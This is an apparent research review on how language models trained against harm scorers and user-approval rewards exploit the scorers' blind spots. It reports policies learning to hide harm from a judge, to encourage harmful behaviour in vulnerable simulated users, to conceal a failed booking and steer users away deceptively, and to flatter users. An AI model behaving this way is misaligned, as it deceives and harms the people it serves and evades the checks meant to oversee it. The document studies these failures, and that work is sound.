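Before any training, the team compared Jev's verdicts with human labels on WildGuardTest, a public collection of prompts and responses. Of 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently missed 30, or 11.2%. It made no confident false alarms, so all its confident errors were of the kind a policy could exploit. A newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses and again no confident false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but then 63% of all responses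 needed a second opinion. Crude persuasion, in the form of an added sentence that claimed the response was safe or cited an authority, changed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts on harmful responses and none of the confident ones.

Other classifiers shared many of these misses. Of the same 30 responses, Llama-Guard-3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar overlap when judges grade text against a rubric. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, language-model judges repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50%. A second judge of the same general kind is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

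The training experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a pool of prompts, 40% of them harmful. The algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. Each group here had eight responses. The basic reward for a response to a harmful prompt was one minus Jev's harm probability. On other prompts, the reward discouraged refusals. Some runs added a helpfulness score on those other prompts, and some replaced Jev's probability with a yes-or-no verdict or with another judge.

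Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, measured harm during training but never supplied rewards. The amount of missed harm is the percentage of all responses to harmful prompts that a reference judge labeled harmful but Jev confidently passed. The missed share counts the same responses as a fraction of those the reference judge labeled harmful. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 of 300 training steps with the last 150.

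Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward. With Qwen3Guard as the reference, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. The missed share rose in nine. With gpt-oss as the reference, the amount fell in ten. Most of these runs therefore show concentration, and none meets the criterion for escape, which is a significant rise in missed harm.

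The table gives the Llama results under the main training settings, with Qwen3Guard as the reference. Each row is one run. The starting values differ because they are averages over the first 50 training steps, when the policies were already changing.

| Reward on harmful prompts | All harmful responses | Missed harm | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
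| Probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness elsewhere | 7.7% → 3.0% | 1.25% → 0.47% | 16.1% → 15.2% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness elsewhere | 13.2% → 1.7% | 1.43% → 0.47% | 10.9% → 27.8% |
| Yes or no | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes or no | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

The first two rows differ only in the random seed. In the first, missed harm fell by 64%, nearly as much as the rest of the harm, which fell by 72%. In the second, missed harm fell by only 25%, while the rest fell by 78%. Because results vary this much between seeds, two runs per condition are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

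The theory of Moya and colleagues offers one reason why missed harm did not take over. At the start of the probability-reward runs, Jev's confident misses were under 2% of all responses to harmful prompts. Even if Jev had passed only half of all those responses, misses would have been less than 4% of what it passed. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, good responses still became more common when that share was 10%. The figures for Jev are averages over prompts, however, so on some prompts most of the responses that passed may have been misses.

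### Binary and graded rewards

The yes-or-no reward led to escape, with missed harm rising by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, both significant increases. The judge was still Jev, and only the form of the reward had changed, to 1 if Jev's harm probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A standard benchmark would not have exposed the problem, because the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded fell from 28.7% for the original model to about 16.5% in both runs.

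Binary rewards give GRPO less to learn from. If all eight responses to a prompt have the same reward, none is above average and the prompt produces no update. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the binary reward and for 70 to 75% when the probability was the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards for this reason but warns that they are safe only to the extent that the score stays close to the real goal.

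Sparse updates explain slow progress better than they explain a rise in missed harm. A more likely cause of the rise is that the binary reward is the same for all passing responses. Suppose Jev assigns a harm probability of 0.05 to a harmful answer it misses and 0.001 to a refusal. Both get a binary reward of 1, so when the policy moves away from an openly harmful answer, the reward does not steer it towards the refusal over the missed harmful answer. The probability reward is slightly higher for the refusal, and GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the standard deviation within the group. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

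The team also ran the binary version of Jev on only one policy, Llama. When they used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini as the reward instead, missed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant.

On Llama, the increase was largest for medical and mental-health prompts. With Jev's binary reward, missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on these prompts, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points on all others. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. It also depends on Qwen3Guard's labels, since gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on the health prompts. It is plausible that judges have trouble with health. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that a model with medical training did worse than a general model of the same size, particularly on errors in medication doses. Combining six judges raised the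 score for telling faulty actions from sound ones only from 0.81 to about 0.85.

A graded score does not by itself prevent escape, since policies also exploited the graded rewards from Wang's judges. Lee and colleagues saw a similar warning sign when they replaced Jev with WildGuard's probabilities. As judged by Qwen3Guard, the two resulting runs were the safest of all, with harmful responses falling from 8.8% to 0.4% in one and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other. As judged by gpt-oss, the harm that WildGuard confidently missed rose in both runs, significantly so in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe. No human checked them, so it is unclear which reference judge was right, but a developer using only Qwen3Guard would have seen no sign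 of a problem.

### How much of the missed harm was real?

The reference judges also make mistakes, so two annotators read a sample of responses from the end of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these 60 (95% interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstated the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold.

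If Qwen3Guard overstated harm by the same factor throughout training, the trends in the table would still hold. The annotators read only late responses, so their labels can't be used to check whether the factor stayed the same. If the policy's style changed during training, Qwen3Guard could have falsely flagged its responses more or less often over time.

The two annotators also disagreed with each other. Their chance-corrected agreement over the whole sample was 0.21, where 1 is perfect. At least one of them chose "harmful" in 33.3% of the disputed passes. They never both chose it for a confident miss.

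Humans labelled as harmful ten responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, the same one. One annotator out of two did not call these responses harmful, so many of them may be borderline cases rather than serious harm that the models overlooked. Even so, the result suggests that adding a stronger judge would fix few confident misses.

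### What carries over to a tail objective

All of these runs trained on the average score, so the study doesn't show what happens under a tail objective. Its binary runs are the closest analogue, because a binary reward treats all passing responses the same, much as a hard-cut tail objective treats all responses below the cutoff the same. If the escape on Llama happened because passing responses all got the same reward, tail training could have the same weakness.

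Whether training removes the harm or moves it where the scorer cannot see it depends on how well low scores reflect harm. When a harmful answer that the scorer misses still scores slightly higher than a safe one, average training keeps pushing the policy towards the safe answer. Tail training ignores the difference and loses that benefit. In the heart-medication example, the missed answer scored lower than the candid one, so average training pushed the policy towards the harmful answer, and ignoring the difference was an advantage for tail training. The contrast between Jev's probability and its binary verdicts suggests that its low scores still carried useful information, at least on Llama, but other scorers may differ.

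Two features of tail training make the analogy imperfect. First, the cutoff falls as the policy improves, so a response that is below it early on can enter the tail later, though a confident miss would be among the last to enter. Second, the tail gradient uses graded scores above the cutoff, so it might not work at all with a binary score. Greenberg and colleagues consider a case where a quarter of all episodes share the worst possible score and a developer trains on the worst 5% in batches of 400. They calculate that the chance of escaping this plateau within a million steps is less than one in ten million.

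The training conversations in Lee and colleagues' study were also single exchanges. For harm that builds up over a long conversation, scorers' blind spot may be larger than the 11% that Jev showed on single responses.

The effect of model size is uncertain too. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer safe questions about images and refuse risky ones. With a crude reward that favoured refusals, a much larger model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as exploiting the reward. That share fell to 19.1% at 8 billion parameters but only to 18.3% at 32 billion. The main failure was refusing harmless requests, so these figures are weak evidence about whether larger models would hide more harm or less.

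## What happens when user approval pulls against the harm scorer?

A policy trained only to get a low harm score can do so by refusing everything, so developers add a second reward for helpfulness or user approval. A harmful answer that the scorer misses would otherwise tie with a refusal, but with the second reward it earns more if users like it. The Jev runs in the previous section largely avoided this conflict because they rewarded helpfulness only on prompts outside the harmful set.

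Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking heart medication, and the developer rewards approval and subtracts a harm term. The numbers in the table are invented. The average objective subtracts the harm score itself. The tail objective has a cutoff of 0.30 and $\alpha = 0.2$, so it subtracts nothing for scores below the cutoff and five times the excess for scores above it.

| Response | Approval | Harm score | Net reward, average objective | Net reward, tail objective |
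|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Careful, candid answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hedged encouragement to stop | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Warm encouragement that the scorer misses | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Blunt encouragement to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | −2.10 |

The refusal ranks first on harm score alone. Once approval counts, the warm encouragement ranks first under both objectives, because its harm score is very low. Average training ranks the candid answer above the hedged encouragement, because the candid answer's lower harm score makes up for its lower approval. The tail objective reverses that order, because it ignores both harm scores and the hedged encouragement has slightly higher approval.

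### Approval rewards in commercial chatbots

OpenAI ran into this kind of conflict in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so this account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

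*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reward at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a response, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The team trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

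In a live test, weighting predicted hearts at 0.1 raised the rate of real hearts by 9.7%, and weighting them at 0.3 raised it by 28%. Average safety scores fell by similar amounts at both weights, while helpfulness fell further at the higher one. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. When the team pushed the reward too hard, the model also started closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

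The heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. The safety reward covered a separate set of adversarial prompts, so it did not directly restrain the model on the everyday prompts where it learned to attract hearts. The published scores are averages, so readers can't tell from them whether a few users got much worse answers.

### Training on simulated approval

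Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for exactly that. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. Training went in rounds:

1. The policy responds in 160 conversations that start from different situations.
2. A model playing the user rates the responses from 1 to 10.
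3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes the responses in the ten best-rated conversations more likely and those in the ten worst-rated less likely.

The team built four environments.

| Environment | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user struggles with a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the behaviour |
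| Booking assistance | The user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | The user asks about a political topic and hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

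The researchers deliberately designed the experiment so that harmful replies could win user approval. In therapy talk, for example, a vulnerable user with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. The researchers tested whether a policy with safety training would learn to exploit this, and it did within a few rounds. One trained policy told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work to sell was a clever plan, and advised her on how to avoid notice. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

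At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. That is unrealistic for therapy, so the team added users who wanted the chatbot to tell them to stop their harmful behaviour. Each conversation began with notes about the user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

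In further runs with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the policy could identify vulnerable users by an arbitrary cue. When the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, the policy learned to target vulnerable users faster than before. In another run, the opening information was the same for everyone, so the policy had to infer from the conversation who was vulnerable. It made more mistakes in that run, where 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users were harmful.

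The way the algorithm picks examples helps explain why 2% was enough. At that rate, about three of every 160 conversations would involve a vulnerable user. If those three got the highest ratings, they would be three of the ten positive examples, or 30%. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that this kind of selection lets even an unlikely harmful strategy into training if it earns a high enough rating.

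### When the average looks fine

Suppose every conversation has a harm score of 0.02 before training, and the 2% with vulnerable users score 0.90 afterwards. The mean rises only from 0.020 to 0.038, which a developer might attribute to noise. CVaR with $\alpha = 0.01$ rises from 0.02 to 0.90, because the worst 1% are now all conversations with vulnerable users. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it rises only to about 0.20, because harmless conversations make up four-fifths of that tail.

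However, a tail measure can reveal targeted harm only if the sample includes the targeted users. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on their harmful policies and often found no change. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the policy's scores matched those of the starting model. The benchmark prompts probably lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. If so, even the worst 1% of benchmark responses would look normal.

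Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made the benchmarks more misleading, because it improved the scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

### Filtering with a harm judge

Williams and colleagues next added a harm judge. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before each round of training and vetoed those it considered harmful. The team tried four designs:

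- The judge answers a general yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot's responses were harmful, and training skips the conversations it flags.
- The judge answers yes or no after reading a long list of principles on matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
- The judge rates harm from 1 to 5, and training skips every conversation rated above 2.
- The judge answers the general question, but the flagged conversations become negative examples instead of dropping out.

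Filtering often reduced harm, but no design was clearly the best, and filtering failed for different reasons in different environments. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned to give harmful responses consistently, even as the judge kept vetoing many of them. It seems to have learned from borderline conversations that passed, then gone further in the same direction. In the first three designs, a veto only removes a conversation from training, whereas a tail objective would push the policy away from what the judge flags.

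In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the booking policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the policy instead learned to talk users out of booking without telling them the booking had failed, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge let this through, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

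This is a case of escape, because a kind of harm the judge overlooked became more common. Users may still have ended up better off, since giving up a trip is usually less serious than arriving without a ticket.

A judge could detect the steering when asked the right question. The researchers measured the steering with GPT-4o-mini too, but asked it specifically about nudging users away from booking. The filter's general question about harm was therefore at least part of the problem.

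Filtering real feedback also had little effect at Meta. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to find examples where users had rewarded unsafe behaviour and removed them from the heart predictor's training data. This only marginally reduced the predictor's bias against safe responses.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues are better evidence that such behaviour can emerge than of how common it would be. All the users were simulated, and the models date from 2024. The booking tool consistently failed, and the policy was told that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. In the action-advice setting, simulated users who took the harmful step had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The policy responded for only one or two turns. The team tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations would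 produce more harm.

### What later experiments found

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of the environments and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or earlier. They used GRPO, the same algorithm as in the Jev study. Half the users were vulnerable, and a separate judge measured how much more harmful the responses to them were. In a check on 150 responses, this judge agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

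Policies again treated vulnerable users worse, but the effect of model size depended on the environment. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between model size and the gap in harm was −0.84. They exploited vulnerable users more in action advice and political questions, where the correlations were 0.81 and 0.72.

To find out why, the researchers changed action advice step by step to resemble therapy talk. Telling the policy it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and greater exploitation. The results came close to those for therapy talk only after the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the groups. Larger models seem better at following an explicit warning, but also at detecting an unstated cue, such as a user fishing for approval.

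Safety training provided some protection. Two seven-billion-parameter models without it exploited vulnerable users in therapy talk about as much as the smallest chat models did. A policy could also earn approval safely, since some of the best-rated responses in therapy talk were harmless and asking the user a question raised ratings in both advice environments. This qualifies the earlier result, because a policy that finds a safe way to please users has less to gain from harming them.

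*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty instead of a filter. The policies played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a model playing a juror to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's belief. Persuasion differs from approval, but both rewards depend on the policy's effect on the listener, not on how the policy achieves it.

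Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could count the facts a policy invented. Over 100 steps of training against a sceptical juror, the count rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The team then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of manipulative tactic that the judge found. The number of types per trial fell by 57% in a four-billion-parameter policy and by 55% in an eight-billion-parameter one, but the penalty also reduced the gains in persuasion. Most of the decrease was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind. Distortions of the facts were harder to remove. The team used the same judge to set the penalty and to measure the result, so some of the decrease may reflect tactics that the judge no longer detected.

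### How selection finds the filter's misses

Even without training, a second reward can favour harmful responses that a scorer misses. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse a common way to choose a chatbot's response. The system samples $N$ responses, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest score from a reward model. They call it "safety hacking" when the chosen response passes the filter but is unsafe.

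Let $p$ be the probability that a sampled response passes the filter, is unsafe, and has a higher reward than any safe response that passes. One such response among the $N$ samples is enough to beat all the safe ones, so

$$P(\text{the chosen response is unsafe}) \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p = 0.01$, this probability is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$ for 100 samples and $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99$ for 500. A better filter with $p = 0.001$ only delays the failure, because the probability still reaches 95% at about 3,000 samples.

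The bound requires some unsafe responses to outscore every safe one, which is a strong assumption. Wachi and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which the outcome depends on how often safe and unsafe responses reach very high rewards.

Choosing among more responses can make the result either safer or less safe, as one simulation shows. In it, 2.5% of the responses that passed the filter were unsafe. The safe responses had a higher true reward, but the reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe ones. With one sample, 2.3% of chosen responses were unsafe, and with 8,192 samples, 99.96% were. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples.

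The effect was much smaller with real language models. The team sampled 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 adversarial prompts, and used the HarmBench classifier to decide which responses were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of chosen responses that were unsafe.

| Safety filter | Reward model | One sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
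| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

With one sample, the reward model makes no difference because it has no alternatives to rank. With 256 samples, the results became less safe with Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF team, but safer with Skywork, using the same responses and filter.

At 256 samples, only 1.6% of choices in the Llama Guard runs were unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. The other unsafe choices occurred because an unsafe response outscored all the safe ones, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

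The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and in the Jev study humans confirmed only a small share of similar disagreements between scorers. This makes the absolute percentages less reliable than the comparison between reward models, which used the same labels.

### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues distinguish two sources of risk. Contamination ($\kappa$) is the share of responses passing the filter that are unsafe. Amplification is any increase in that share when the system favours high-reward responses.

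Staying close to the distribution of filtered responses limits amplification. To measure closeness, take each response's probability under the final policy, divide it by its probability among the filtered responses, and average this ratio over the policy's own responses. The result, $C$, is 1 if selection changes nothing and grows as the policy concentrates on fewer responses. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2 discussed earlier. For any policy that gives only responses that pass the filter,

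$$\big|P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

If $\kappa = 0.01$ and $C = 2$, the right-hand side is about 0.10, so at most 11% of responses are unsafe, regardless of the number of samples. By contrast, a policy that gave only unsafe responses would have a $C$ of at least 100.

The limit cannot remove contamination. At $C = 1$, the policy gives unsafe responses exactly as often as they occur among the filtered ones. The bound is two-sided, so it also restricts improvement. If $\kappa = 0.091$ and $C = 1.05$, the unsafe share must be between about 2.7% and 15.5%.

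The researchers then tried a cautious rule that samples from the filtered responses, giving only limited extra weight to high rewards, instead of choosing the highest-reward response. In the simulation, the unsafe share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every sample size. But with Skywork and 256 samples, the cautious rule chose unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest reward. Skywork tended to rank safe responses higher, so limiting its influence lost some of that benefit.

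A KL penalty similarly limits how much training can amplify misses, though it measures distance from the starting model rather than from the filtered responses. If misses make up 1% of the starting model's responses, raising their share to 11% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.17 nats, and raising it to 100% requires at least 4.6 nats. A small penalty may therefore let misses become much more common.

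### From a filter to a tail objective

A filter's threshold is fixed, so the filter has no further effect once every response passes. A tail objective's cutoff moves during training, so it can later reach some of the harmful responses that users like, though the last ones it reaches are those the scorer confidently rates as harmless.

A filter is stricter than a tail objective in one respect, since user approval cannot reverse a rejection. Under a tail objective, approval can outweigh the harm penalty if the developer gives the penalty too little weight.

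Selecting among samples also leaves the policy unchanged, so $\kappa$ stays the same for a given prompt and filter. Training can raise $\kappa$, because each update changes which responses the policy produces. The 63% and 99% figures and the percentages from the language-model experiments therefore don't predict what tail training would do.

Neither a filter nor a tail objective distinguishes between harm scores on the safe side of the threshold, so the second reward determines which of those responses are favored. A developer cannot judge how dangerous this is from the scorer's accuracy alone, because the outcome also depends on whether users or the reward model prefer the harmful responses that the scorer misses to safe ones.

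None of these experiments combined an approval reward with a tail objective, so it is unknown how much this matters in a real chatbot.

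## What happens to harm that appears only after the conversation?

In the experiments on user approval, a careful reader could usually find the harm in the transcript, even when the harm scorer missed it. Delayed harm isn't in the transcript, because it appears only after the scored conversation has ended, for instance when the user acts on bad advice, keeps believing something false, or comes to depend on the chatbot.

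In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that something had already gone wrong. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that it didn't sound like them. Others adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships because of those beliefs. Still others had become so dependent that they asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Answering that question once does no harm, but these users can no longer decide without asking, and that harm isn't visible in any single reply.

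### What a transcript does not determine

Let $X$ be a transcript and $D$ the delayed harm that follows it. The best prediction anyone can make from the transcript is the average delayed harm over all conversations with that transcript, $\mathbb{E}[D \mid X]$. The variation in delayed harm then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(D) = \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[D \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(D \mid X)\big]$$

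A better classifier can capture more of the variation in harm that depends on the transcript, but not the variation between conversations with identical transcripts. Suppose two users get the same draft of a breakup message. One sends it and regrets it, while the other deletes it the next day. A larger classifier or more careful labelling can't separate these cases, because the difference arose after the conversation ended.

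A developer who trains on the average harm score wouldn't need the scorer to distinguish conversations that lead to harm later from those that don't. If the scorer gave the correct average delayed harm for every transcript, lowering the average score would lower average delayed harm by the same amount. Such a scorer is hard to build because the people who label its training data also read only the transcript, so they have to guess what happened next. To correct their guesses, the developer would need to follow up with users.

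Even the best possible predictor can underestimate tail harm. Suppose 1,000 users get the same reply, which seriously harms ten of them (a true harm of 1) and leaves the rest unharmed. The best possible score for every conversation is 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the CVaR of the true harm is 1, but the CVaR of the scores is only 0.01. In general, the CVaR of the best prediction is never higher than the CVaR of the harm itself, because the prediction averages the worst outcomes with milder ones. In ordinary traffic, many other conversations would score above 0.01, so all 1,000 would probably be outside the tail.

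### Trading visible harm for later harm

Training can also increase delayed harm by favouring a response style that causes it. In an invented example, style A is blunt and sometimes upsets people. Style B is soothing and encourages users to come back to the chatbot instead of talking to friends.

| Response style | Visible harm | Later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

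If the scorer measures visible harm perfectly and the tail's cutoff is 0.05, style A is in the tail and style B is not, so training moves the policy away from A. If the policy moves to B, the harm score falls by 0.07 while total harm rises by 0.02.

Training on the average favors style B from the start. A tail objective with a cutoff of 0.30 rates the two styles equally, but it also favors B once the cutoff falls below 0.08, so tail training may only delay the switch to B.

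Total harm still falls if later harm rises by less than visible harm falls. Here visible harm falls by 0.07 when a conversation switches from A to B, so B would be an improvement if its later harm were below 0.08. The condition applies to the sum over all conversations, so total harm can fall even if some switches increase it. Suppose a third style, C, has a visible harm of 0.01 and a later harm of 0.01. Each switch from A to B adds 0.02 to total harm, and each switch from A to C removes 0.07. Total harm falls as long as fewer than seven in nine (78%) of the switches are to B.

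The sum also includes conversations outside the tail, which training can alter as a side effect. If the worst 1% of conversations all moved from A to C, average harm over all conversations would fall by only 0.0007. A rise of about 0.0007 in the average later harm of the other 99% would cancel the gain, and a developer who measured only visible harm would not notice the rise.

### Signs of later harm in 1.5 million conversations

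Sharma and colleagues provide the largest set of data on how often chatbot conversations might lead to such harm. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment:

- Reality distortion: the user ends up with false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion: the user adopts moral judgments that don't reflect their own values.
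- Action distortion: the user acts, or lets the chatbot act for them, in ways that conflict with their values.

A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could disempower the user, as when Claude confirms a delusion. The team counted disempowerment as actual only if the user's messages showed that it had happened, for example by expressing regret or describing an action based on a false belief. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations, roughly 110,000, from "none" to "severe".

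Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, while the team found no actual value judgment distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

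The researchers think the figures for actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Most users with signs of actual reality distortion still believed what Claude had told them, so they had no reason to complain.

False alarms could push the figures the other way, and the validation was too small to rule this out. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second result is weak evidence because there are only four levels, and a rater who always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. The team checked the classifiers for actual disempowerment on only a handful of positive examples, but argues that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones during the search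 for those examples. Still, false alarms in only 0.05% of conversations would account for the whole figure for actual reality distortion. The screening step also removed 11.7% of the conversations that Opus would have rated as having moderate or severe potential, according to a separate test.

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the team analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with actual reality distortion were also above average, but those with actual action distortion were well below it, partly because the classifier often identified them by the user's regret. Users therefore seem to mark down this kind of harm only once they notice it. The evidence is limited because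 people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

A reward model trained on human preferences might inherit this bias, so Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the best of $N$. The share of disempowering choices barely changed as $N$ grew, so the reward model neither amplified the problem, as training directly on thumbs-up ratings might, nor reduced it. The model that labelled responses as disempowering sometimes labelled near-identical answers differently, and this noise may have hidden a small effect.

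### Feedback before and after the outcome

If users approve of bad advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out, a developer could ask for their feedback later. To avoid the wait, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested having a language model simulate the outcome before anyone gives feedback. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let $s$ be the relevant facts about the world, such as whether a television really has the resolution a shopper needs. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let $U(s,z)$ be how well things turn out for the user on average. Then

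$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s,z)]$$

In foresight feedback, the facts come from the user's beliefs, $b$. The chatbot influences those beliefs, so it can raise its reward by making the user too optimistic. In hindsight feedback, the facts come from a separate world model, $P$, that doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input. Misleading the user no longer helps, because it leaves $P$ unchanged and leads the user to choose badly. This holds even if $P$ is somewhat inaccurate, since the chatbot gains nothing by distorting what it says to match the errors.

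In the main experiment, a shopping task, each customer chose between three products. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The chatbot knew every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, who talked to chatbots from two stores and then chose which store's service they preferred. With immediate feedback, they chose before learning anything more, while with hindsight feedback they first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training.

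True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on the customers' choices without the reward model that PPO uses.

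| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

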